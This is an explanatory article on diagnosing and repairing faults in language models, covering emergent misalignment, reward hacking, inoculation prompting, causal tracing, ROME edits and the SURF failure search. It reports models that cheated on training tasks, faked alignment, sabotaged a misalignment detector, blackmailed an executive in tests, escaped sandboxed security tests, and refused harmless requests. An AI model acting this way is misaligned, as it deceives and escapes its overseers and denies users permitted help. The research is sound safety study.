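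The steering experiments are strong evidence for OpenAI's diagnosis, but the diagnosis was incomplete. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found other features that had weakened during the fine-tuning. Reactivating some of these also suppressed the misalignment.

Outsiders have since reached a similar diagnosis with open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four such models, and strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They then searched a million web documents from a public pre-training collection for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible source of the features, but text can activate a feature without having caused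 it to form. Testing whether they were the source would require repeating the pre-training without them.

### A repair with about 120 examples

Wang and colleagues easily repaired the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1 percent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5 percent misaligned.

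None of this required the persona features. Because health advice worked, someone who knew that the model had become malicious, but not that insecure code was the cause, could have made most of the same repair. Knowing the cause still helped with the original fault, since the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The researchers warned that their result applies to this kind of misalignment and that such light training may not fix other faults.

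The features may be more useful for detection. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5 percent bad data. The misalignment score stayed at zero until bad examples made up 25 percent of the data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

Tests on open models mostly support the view that emergent misalignment is easy to avoid or reverse. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Stopping fine-tuning early usually prevented the misalignment and kept over 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), most kinds of good data reduced misalignment to a low level, whether or not they matched the bad data.

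*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but this was partly because the good and bad datasets differed in superficial ways. Once the researchers had evened out these differences, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again, so a little more training may undo a quick repair.

OpenAI's case was also unusually favourable. The researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grading model could easily spot it, and they had copies of the model from just before and after a short, narrow training run. A developer investigating a commercial model may have none of these advantages.

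### Cheating in Anthropic's training environments

Wang and colleagues also trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, a form of reward hacking. These models scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but deceived users and undermined oversight more often.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a much larger study. They took a model fresh from pre-training, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic used for its commercial models. According to the researchers, whom thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model learned to cheat and developed other faults at the same point in training. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the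 researchers asked it to work on the code for their study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

They then applied ordinary safety training, which rewarded good answers to chat-like requests. Misalignment disappeared from the chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some agentic tests, where the model works through a task with tools. The Decoder points out in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* that such a fault is especially hard to notice because the model behaves normally in conversation. Chat training had left a similar gap in the Claude models that blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's tests.

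Others have reproduced the result, but not consistently. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained an open Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by writing the expected answers into the code. Misalignment rose in the training runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in the others. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's reproduction on other open models found consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment, and its title indicates that its own outcome was similar. Whether cheating leads to worse behaviour therefore seems to depend on details of the model and its training that nobody has yet identified.

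### Five attempts at repair

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several repairs besides the chat training. The most surprising was inoculation prompting, in which the developer instructs the model during training that cheating is allowed, then leaves that instruction out at deployment.

| Repair | Effect on misalignment | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training on chats | None left in chat tests, but up to 70% left in some agentic tests | What good chat answers look like |
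| Deleting the examples of cheating | No improvement | How to recognise cheating |
| Preventing the cheating | Effective | The loopholes in each training task |
| More varied safety training | Effective | The kinds of work the model will do |
| Inoculation prompting | 75 to 90% less | What fault the training may teach |

Surprisingly, deleting the examples of cheating didn't help. thezvi attributes this to traces of the same tendency in the remaining examples. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar failure with invented records of AI agents at work. Models trained on the records still became misaligned after the harmful actions were removed, perhaps because of the choice of words or the order of the steps in what remained. The experiments did not establish which was responsible. A keyword search like the one OpenAI used for goblins would not catch such a tendency.

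Preventing the cheating addresses the fault at its source, and even partial success seems worthwhile. thezvi reads the results as showing that when cheating works only half the time, the damage is roughly halved. But the developer has to find the loopholes before the model does, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

More varied safety training requires a different kind of foresight, because it has to cover the situations in which the model will work. thezvi doubts that it generalises any better than the chat training did, and expects it to fail in situations it doesn't cover. Penalising the bad reasoning that a model writes down is riskier, because the model can learn to hide the reasoning and keep misbehaving.

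Inoculation prompting removes the need to search for loopholes, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its commercial models. But the model in the study still learned to cheat, and the repair only kept the cheating from spreading into sabotage and deceit. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Oliver Habryka objected that nobody can tell a model to cheat on a task that really matters. Vie, who tests models for weaknesses at OpenAI, replied that cheating on such tasks is tolerable as long as someone can check the results by other means. Habryka answered that nobody can do that for many important tasks, because one way to cheat is to fool the people checking.

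### Why permission to cheat might help

*Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan and colleagues (2025), gives the simplest demonstration of the method. A model was trained on example answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added during training. When the instruction was absent, the trained model wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

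Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate study also called *Inoculation Prompting*, explain this by how much training still has to change. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 0.01 under an ordinary prompt and 0.9 under a prompt that asks for cheating. The loss is then

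−ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 without the request, and −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1 with it.

When the prompt already asks the model to cheat, becoming more inclined to cheat would barely improve its performance in training, so its default behaviour changes little. If this explanation is right, the prompts that best bring out a fault should also best prevent the model from learning it. Wichers and colleagues found a noisy correlation of this kind in all four of their settings.

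This doesn't fully explain Anthropic's result, because that model did learn to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that pre-training had linked cheating with bad character, and that permission breaks the link because cheating suggests a malicious assistant only when it goes against the developer's wishes. The control in which users requested insecure code for teaching fits this account.

The model may instead learn to misbehave only when it sees the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a 2026 study by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, found that irrelevant fixed prompts could also keep learned traits, both wanted and unwanted, from appearing elsewhere. When they varied the prompt's wording to weaken this effect, the wanted traits returned, but so did some of the unwanted ones.

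That appears to explain only part of the benefit. The rest appears to be genuine, although how much may vary with the fault and the training method. If the explanation were complete, a meaningless prompt would work as well as a relevant one, but Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts had a much smaller effect, and *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found relevant prompts better than placebos. Restoring the prompt would also bring the fault back in full. Strong inoculation cut misalignment in three small models from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent, and some of the protection remained even with the prompt present.

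The method also requires knowing something about the fault in advance, because a developer cannot write a prompt that asks for a misbehaviour nobody has thought of. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* suggests that more complex faults may need more detailed prompts, which would make the method less useful to a developer with only a general idea of what to prevent. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general permission worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning needed prompts that described the particular kind of cheating.

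Wichers and colleagues also found that some inoculated models complied with harmful requests more often, and that extra passes over the training data sometimes weakened the protection. The method does little when fixing a fault requires the model to give a better answer as well as avoid a bad one. In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, it rarely led models to reject a user's false claim and give the correct answer.

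### Behaviours that earlier training has tied together

MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation depends on an unintended link between cheating and malice. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created such links using documents about fictitious characters, so that training a model on one of a character's habits brought out the other. Further tests showed that these links can be specific. One character was interested in quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. Among models given the documents about this character, one fine-tuned to show an interest in artificial intelligence never expressed the wish to conquer humanity, and one fine-tuned on chemistry did so in 10 percent of answers. Across the three characters, training one of the models on similar but different habits brought out the second habit in at most 10 percent of answers, compared with at least 49 percent after training on the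 habit from the documents.

A developer could therefore test a model after several kinds of fine-tuning and still miss the one that triggers the fault. Looking for a simple overlap between the two habits inside the model might not help either. Hahm and colleagues subtracted the direction they had measured for the second habit, then steered models towards the first. The second habit still appeared in up to 60 to 80 percent of answers at the most effective settings.

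Once they knew about a link, though, they could disable it. They trained the models to be less likely to give answers showing the second habit, then fine-tuned them on the first habit as before. The second habit no longer appeared at all, and the first was unaffected. The repair in this experiment was easy, but it depended on the harder work of discovering which two behaviours were connected.

Breaking a link that came from ordinary pre-training may be harder. Jose and Stastny tried to do so by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, since it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model seemed to accept the idea, as it spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that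 had never seen the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, and the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Stating the same idea in the prompt during training did prevent the misalignment in models that had not seen the documents.

However, when the documents associated reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, models that learned to cheat also adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents are better at forming associations than at overriding existing ones. They think the failed attempt may have strengthened the association between cheating and misalignment by dwelling on it. Interviewing the model would not have revealed this, because its answers reflected the belief the researchers had wanted to teach.

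### Faults that return with the right cue

Several studies from 2026 tested whether repaired models still misbehave in situations that resemble the bad training. Dubiński and colleagues examined three common repairs: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. After each repair, the models appeared to behave well on the usual questions. The researchers then asked the same questions with a cue from the training data, such as a request to format the answer as Python code. They also retested the models trained on insecure code written for teaching, which had passed the original tests.

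| Training | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

The cue brought back far more than insecure code. The models again gave harmful and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects.

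Adding good data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in, so OpenAI's easy repair held up fairly well in this test. The remaining fault is small but hard to find. Bad answers appear 0.41 percent of the time, so even a tester who already had the right cue would need about 730 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

With inoculation prompting, the cues were harder to predict. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31 percent of the time. The inoculation prompt, used during training, told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without any prompt, most of the inoculated models identified as Hitler in no more than 1 percent of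 answers. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100 percent, well above that of models trained without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in some models.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's 75 to 90 percent reduction, because MacDiarmid and colleagues tested without the training prompt and used a different kind of training. Their reinforcement learning had two features that seem to help. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt fell from 21.6 to 11.6 percent, and similar prompts had no effect. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from answers that included their reasoning, misalignment fell from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Misalignment remained, especially in agentic tests, when MacDiarmid and colleagues instead used supervised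 fine-tuning on finished episodes with rewritten prompts. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so it is still unclear how much misbehaviour a cue would bring back in a commercial model.

Changing the cue to something users would never type doesn't solve the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token and trained a large open model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave only where that token appears. They then trained the model to give dangerous advice when the token was present. Without the token, it gave such advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model given the same prompts but not the documents. But even without the token, the model misbehaved more when prompts resembled those used in training. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well, and the new method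 was unreliable on a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

Adding good data can even strengthen a hidden fault. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples in which an unwanted trait always appeared with a particular feature in the prompt. These examples alone taught the models little or nothing. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind of task, the models learned to show the trait whenever the feature was present. They argue that the bad examples alone leave it unclear whether the trait belongs with the task or with the feature, and that the clean examples resolve this by showing the task without the trait.

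In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the identifying feature was an inoculation prompt, and the bad examples showed cheating. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7 percent of the time, slightly more than the untrained model's 4.3 percent. When clean examples were mixed in, the rate rose to 15.7 percent, while behaviour under an ordinary prompt hardly changed. A dataset that looks harmless when tested alone may therefore cause harm when combined with other data. A developer could create the same contrast by accident by inoculating only the tasks where cheating is likely. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data, so the size of the effect in commercial training is unknown.

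Knowing how a model was trained therefore matters more for checking a repair than for making it. Wang and colleagues repaired a model with data unrelated to its fault, but only someone who knows that the fault came from code would think to test the result with questions formatted as code. An outsider is unlikely to find the right cue, even with many general tests. Access to the model's activations may narrow the search. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. Similarity of internal states predicted a cue's strength better than similarity of wording did, but measuring it still requires knowing the inoculation prompt.

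In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and kept reasoning that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence to the contrary. Anthropic searched its training data and models for the origin of this biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but adding more alignment training reduced the bias on a held-out test. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because Anthropic doesn't know what taught the models to reason this way, it also doesn't know which situations most resemble that training, where the repair is most likely to fail.

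## Locating a fact inside a model and editing it

Anthropic reduced its models' biased reasoning without finding the cause. By contrast, researchers studying factual knowledge published a method in 2022 for finding where a model recalls a fact, and another for rewriting it there. A year later, a different group showed that knowing the location was almost no help in choosing which layer to rewrite. Facts suit this kind of experiment because each has one right answer, so researchers can measure the diagnosis and the repair separately.

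### Causal tracing

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, the token's hidden state. Each layer adds two things to that state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms what is already there. For token i and layer l,

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l),

where h is the hidden state, a is the contribution from attention and m is the contribution from the feed-forward network.

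Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which hidden states matter when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's input for the words "The Space Needle". The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
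3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the saved copy. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

They repeat the third run for every token and layer. The importance of a hidden state is the amount of probability its restoration brings back:

effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted).

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention contribution brought back only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers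 retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the sentence.

### ROME

To test this diagnosis, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME. It changes one weight matrix, W, in one feed-forward network. ROME treats W as a memory in which a key k, a list of numbers that stands for a subject, retrieves a value v = Wk, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

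1. Find the key. ROME runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations that enter W at the last token. The result is k*.
2. Find the value. ROME searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
3. Insert the pair. ROME replaces W with

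Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C records how the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text vary and overlap.

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, so the memory now returns the new fact. For any other key k, the output moves by (v* − Wk*) times the fraction

k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*.

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle and 0 for a subject whose key has no overlap with k*. Ŵ changes the outputs for the sampled keys less in total than any other matrix that stores the new pair exactly. But the output for a subject with a partly similar key still moves partway towards Paris, so the formula implies that the edit will have side effects.

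Meng and colleagues measured such effects with CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert. For each edit they checked whether the model preferred the new answer, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether it kept the right answer for related subjects. These are the results of 2,000 edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters:

| Method | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Related subjects still right |
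|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but ruined most answers about related subjects, while ROME lost only about four points on those answers. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with the limited form of fine-tuning. They found the ROME texts more consistent with the inserted fact but somewhat less fluent, which did not show up in the scores. A ROME edit also works in only one direction. After an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the model can still name it as Seattle's landmark unless a second edit changes that.

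Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at other layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best roughly where tracing had found the largest effects, which seemed to confirm that researchers can learn where to edit a fact by locating it.

### Whether the location helps with the edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, because an average over many facts would hide differences between them. If location matters for editing, and tracing finds one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, the first should be easier to edit in layer 5 and the second in layer 17.

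They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured tracing as the fraction of the lost probability that restoration brought back. In one sentence about the Space Needle, for example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration to 0.462 would score 0.5. They then used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers, and scored each edit as

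(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. A perfect edit scores 1.

Tracing effects often peaked outside the layers that editing methods change. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, but for many facts the effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME's edits at layer 6 still scored 99 percent on average. Facts with larger tracing effects at that layer were slightly harder to edit there (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

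Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in editing success each measurement could explain:

| Information used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The choice of layer mattered less than the first figure suggests. ROME averaged above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7 percent probably reflects failures at that one layer. The high averages elsewhere also left little variation for tracing to predict.

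The paper's other experiments are a better test because success varied more. They added three editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The four additional tasks were to erase a fact, strengthen it, bring back the answer the model had given under noise, and force the right answer despite the noise. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most reliably with forcing the right answer despite noise, a task that is almost the tracing experiment itself and has little practical use. It barely helped with erasing a fact, which is closer to a real repair.

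The result held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and another way of locating facts. It also held when Hase and colleagues scored edits by how well they avoided changing the model's output about related subjects. Tracing therefore did not predict which edits would be safe, at least by this narrow measure.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work far from the traced location because every layer adds to the same running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any middle layer could hold any fact, citing evidence that reordering a model's layers does little harm. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that reordering does serious damage, which would make their own explanation surprising, and they do not resolve the conflict.

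They also argue that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds where information about a fact is present while the model computes its answer, but an editor needs to know where a change would best alter that answer. On this view, the diagnosis can be correct and still give little guidance for the repair. Tracing did narrow the search by pointing to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, but it did not identify which layer to edit.

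### Later findings on location

These older experiments used small models and short statements of fact, and Hase and colleagues warned that larger models might behave differently. Several later studies support the separation between locating a fact and knowing how to edit it, and some cast doubt on whether the facts were located correctly.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for studying where models hold facts, reports that the location changed with the wording. Tracing placed the answer "Paris" at layer 16 for one sentence about the Eiffel Tower, at layer 12 for a second and at layer 20 for a third. An editor relying on the trace would not know which layer to choose. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that tracing patterns do not separate facts from grammar. It also found ROME edits brittle. One edit changed the verb after "the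 authors" from "are" to "is" but did not change the verb after "the pilots", which suggests that ROME had changed a link between particular words rather than a rule of grammar.

The relationship between tracing effects and editing success can also differ between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success rose and fell together across the layers (correlation 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. Both correlations compare layers, so even the high one does not show that tracing would find the best layer for an individual fact.

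Researchers also often change something at a suspected location and, if the behaviour changes, take this as support for their diagnosis, as OpenAI did with its persona features. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch (2025) tested how strong this evidence is. They used Alpaca-7B, whose attention consists of 1,024 separate units called heads, and picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple adjustment to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of adjustment to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

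The first comparison was weaker evidence than it seemed that the chosen heads controlled truthfulness, because it depended on a crude edit that happened to suit those heads. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible adjustment to each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and nearly as well as training that could adjust all the heads. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were just as effective.

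Edits in many places can work, which is convenient for someone who only wants to change a behaviour but less reassuring for safety. Although Wang and Veitch checked that the answers stayed informative, two edits that make a model equally truthful could still have different side effects.

### What ten edits did to the rest of a model

The usual tests of an edit look at related facts. Pope and colleagues searched much more widely by comparing long answers from two versions of a model. One language model describes how the versions differ, and another tests each description blind. The prompts are grouped by subject, and each description is based on about 20 answers from each version in one group. The testing model rates from 0 to 100 how well a new answer from that group fits the description of the original model. In the editing study, it made 200 such ratings for each description. Pope and colleagues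 keep a description only if the ratings separate the two versions better than chance. They also correct for the number of descriptions tested, which limits the expected share of false ones among those kept to 5 percent.

They first tested the method on differences they had planted. They instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power, and the method recovered the persona in every run, for all 36 personas. Because the method samples typical answers, it may miss rare failures.

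Pope and colleagues then used ROME to make ten edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another. By the usual measures, the edits went well. Accuracy on the edited questions rose from 36 to 98 percent, and it rose equally on reworded versions. Related facts were about 80 percent stable. But accuracy on questions about what followed from the new facts rose only from 57 to 59 percent.

The comparison of long answers gave a different picture. These are the average numbers of confirmed differences over three runs, alongside those for the model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter:

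| Prompts | Differences proposed | Confirmed after ten edits | Confirmed after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 41 | 0 |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 37 | 10 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 13 | 1 |

After the edits, yes-or-no benchmark scores on the personality statements changed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. The long answers changed more. When asked about shyness or anxiety, the original model gave conversational answers, while the edited one produced diagnoses and rating scales. On statements about escaping restrictions, the edited model wrote more about imprisonment and about building armies of allied AIs, although its rate of agreement changed by only about one point.

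Some of these changes may come from the content or format of the edits. One edit placed a man's last home in Tirana, which could explain the drift into Albanian politics, and Pope and colleagues suspect that the rating scales came from the edits' question format. They did not test either idea. Repeating the ten edits with different facts, and then at a different layer, would show how much of the damage depends on the inserted facts and how much on the layer.

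The exact counts are less certain than the existence of side effects. When Pope and colleagues replaced the judging model with two others, the average number of confirmed differences per set of prompts fell from 29 to 14 with one and 17 with the other. A language model also wrote the broad summaries, such as the drift towards justifying harm, and nobody tested those separately.

The unlearned model's side effects were easier to predict because they appeared on prompts that resembled what the training had suppressed, which was knowledge about named characters and things. On sentences about people and things, the model sometimes left blanks, repeated the prompt or gave someone the wrong role. Even using the clearest of these differences, the judge correctly ranked a pair of answers, one from each version, only 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

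Anyone who can run both the old and new versions of the model can do this kind of check without access to the weights or knowledge of the training, but outsiders usually don't have the old version. In the editing study, the check cost about ten cents per proposed difference.

### A side effect that could be located

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026), which locates a side effect of post-training and suggests that developers could repair such effects with small, targeted changes. Laubrock asked six open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On average, post-training made the models worse at this. Laubrock could still recover the right answer from their hidden states using simple classifiers, so the models had the information but used it poorly when answering.

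For two of the models, Laubrock combined the lower layers from before supervised fine-tuning with the upper layers from after it. This is possible because both versions came from the same weights. The percentages below, converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores, show how often a model would rank an AI-written textbook summary as more AI-like than a human-written one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

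| Model | Before fine-tuning | After | After, with early layers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 62% | 49% | 66% (8 of 32 layers) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 36% | 50% (16 of 32 layers) |

Restoring the early layers removed the loss in both models. Laubrock then used a method related to causal tracing, copying hidden states from one version into the other while it ran. Halfway through the network, copying the states for the text itself made no difference, but copying those for the question and answer cue that followed the text restored Apertus almost to its original level. By that depth, the loss was in how the model used the text to answer the question.

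Here the experiment that locates the fault also removes it, so diagnosis leads to repair much more directly than it did for Hase and colleagues. But Laubrock did not test whether the combined models still follow instructions, which was the purpose of the fine-tuning. Combining layers can also lower the score. With eight fine-tuned layers beneath its original upper layers, Apertus scored about 36 percent, worse than either complete version.

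A separate experiment shows that a small correction can work on some kinds of text and fail on others. Laubrock fine-tuned the original OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgments of whether news texts were AI-written. With correct labels, the model scored about 94 percent on newspaper articles and 84 percent on textbook summaries, compared with 48 and 51 percent with random labels. On chat messages, it scored 34 percent with correct labels and 44 percent with random ones. A developer who tested only articles and textbook summaries would have missed this failure. It occurred because some features that mark a news article as AI-written are more common in human chat messages, and the model applied what it had learned from news to both.

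This correction did not use the location either, because the training adjusted every layer. To test localised repair directly, researchers would retrain only the early layers, retrain an equal number of later ones for comparison, and check the assistant's other skills in both cases. Laubrock points out that small edits already work for an undesirable purpose, since other researchers have removed a model's refusals by deleting a single direction from its activations.

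A location found in one model may not apply to another, so a developer would have to repeat the diagnosis for each model. Fine-tuning had also improved several models' judgments of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the original model transferred up to 82 percent of this improvement. In Apertus, it transferred at most 23 percent, and most of the improvement came from the tokens after the statement. Laubrock could diagnose each model and trace both changes to supervised fine-tuning because the developers of OLMo and Apertus had published copies of their models from each stage of training.

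## Tracing failures in an open model whose training data is public

Laubrock could trace a side effect to one stage of training because the developers had published their models from each stage. Tülu 3 is a family of assistants built on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Its developers, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also released the post-training data and code, so anyone with enough computing power can read the data, change it and train the model again.

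*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) also compares versions of its smallest model, each retrained with one block of fine-tuning data left out. OpenAI's account of the goblins and Anthropic's of Opus 4.8 lack this kind of comparison. Without the safety data, the model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 and most other scores barely moved. Without a set of real user chats, its score on a chat benchmark fell from 12.4 to 7.5, but its safety score rose to 95.2. Such experiments are affordable at this size, since fine-tuning the model took 32 GPUs six hours, or about $480 at a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

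### Accidental patterns in separately built datasets

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one thing, but a dataset can also contain patterns that nobody intended. If the prompts in a coding dataset use unusually formal language, the model may learn to answer formal prompts with code. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), none of whom worked at Ai2, named this problem after the separate chunks of data that cause it.

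Their simplest example comes from a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it said this was incorrect and gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. Its answers depended more on the wording of the question than on the sum. In 20 attempts each, Haiku always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers tried dozens of other wordings and found no rule that explained the results. They suspect that some feature of the prompt triggers a habit of contradicting the user, but they could not look for the source of that habit because Anthropic's training data is private.

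### SURF, a search that needs only the model's answers

To find such failures, Murray and colleagues built SURF, which works on any model that answers prompts. It starts with a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a pool of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". Each round has four steps:

1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes from the pool.
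2. The model under test answers them, and a judging model scores each answer from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far and gives each attribute a the weight w(a) = Σ sⱼ, where the sum covers the kept prompts that contain a, and sⱼ is the score of prompt j.
4. The next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

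An attribute that appears in two kept prompts with scores of 80 and 90 therefore gets a weight of 170, and the search concentrates on combinations that have already caused problems. The researchers took their attributes from Tülu 3's public prompts, even when they tested closed models.

They ran SURF on models that were current in late 2025. These are the percentages of the final 75 outputs from each search that showed the failure:

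| Model | Unnecessary code | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 9 | 1 |
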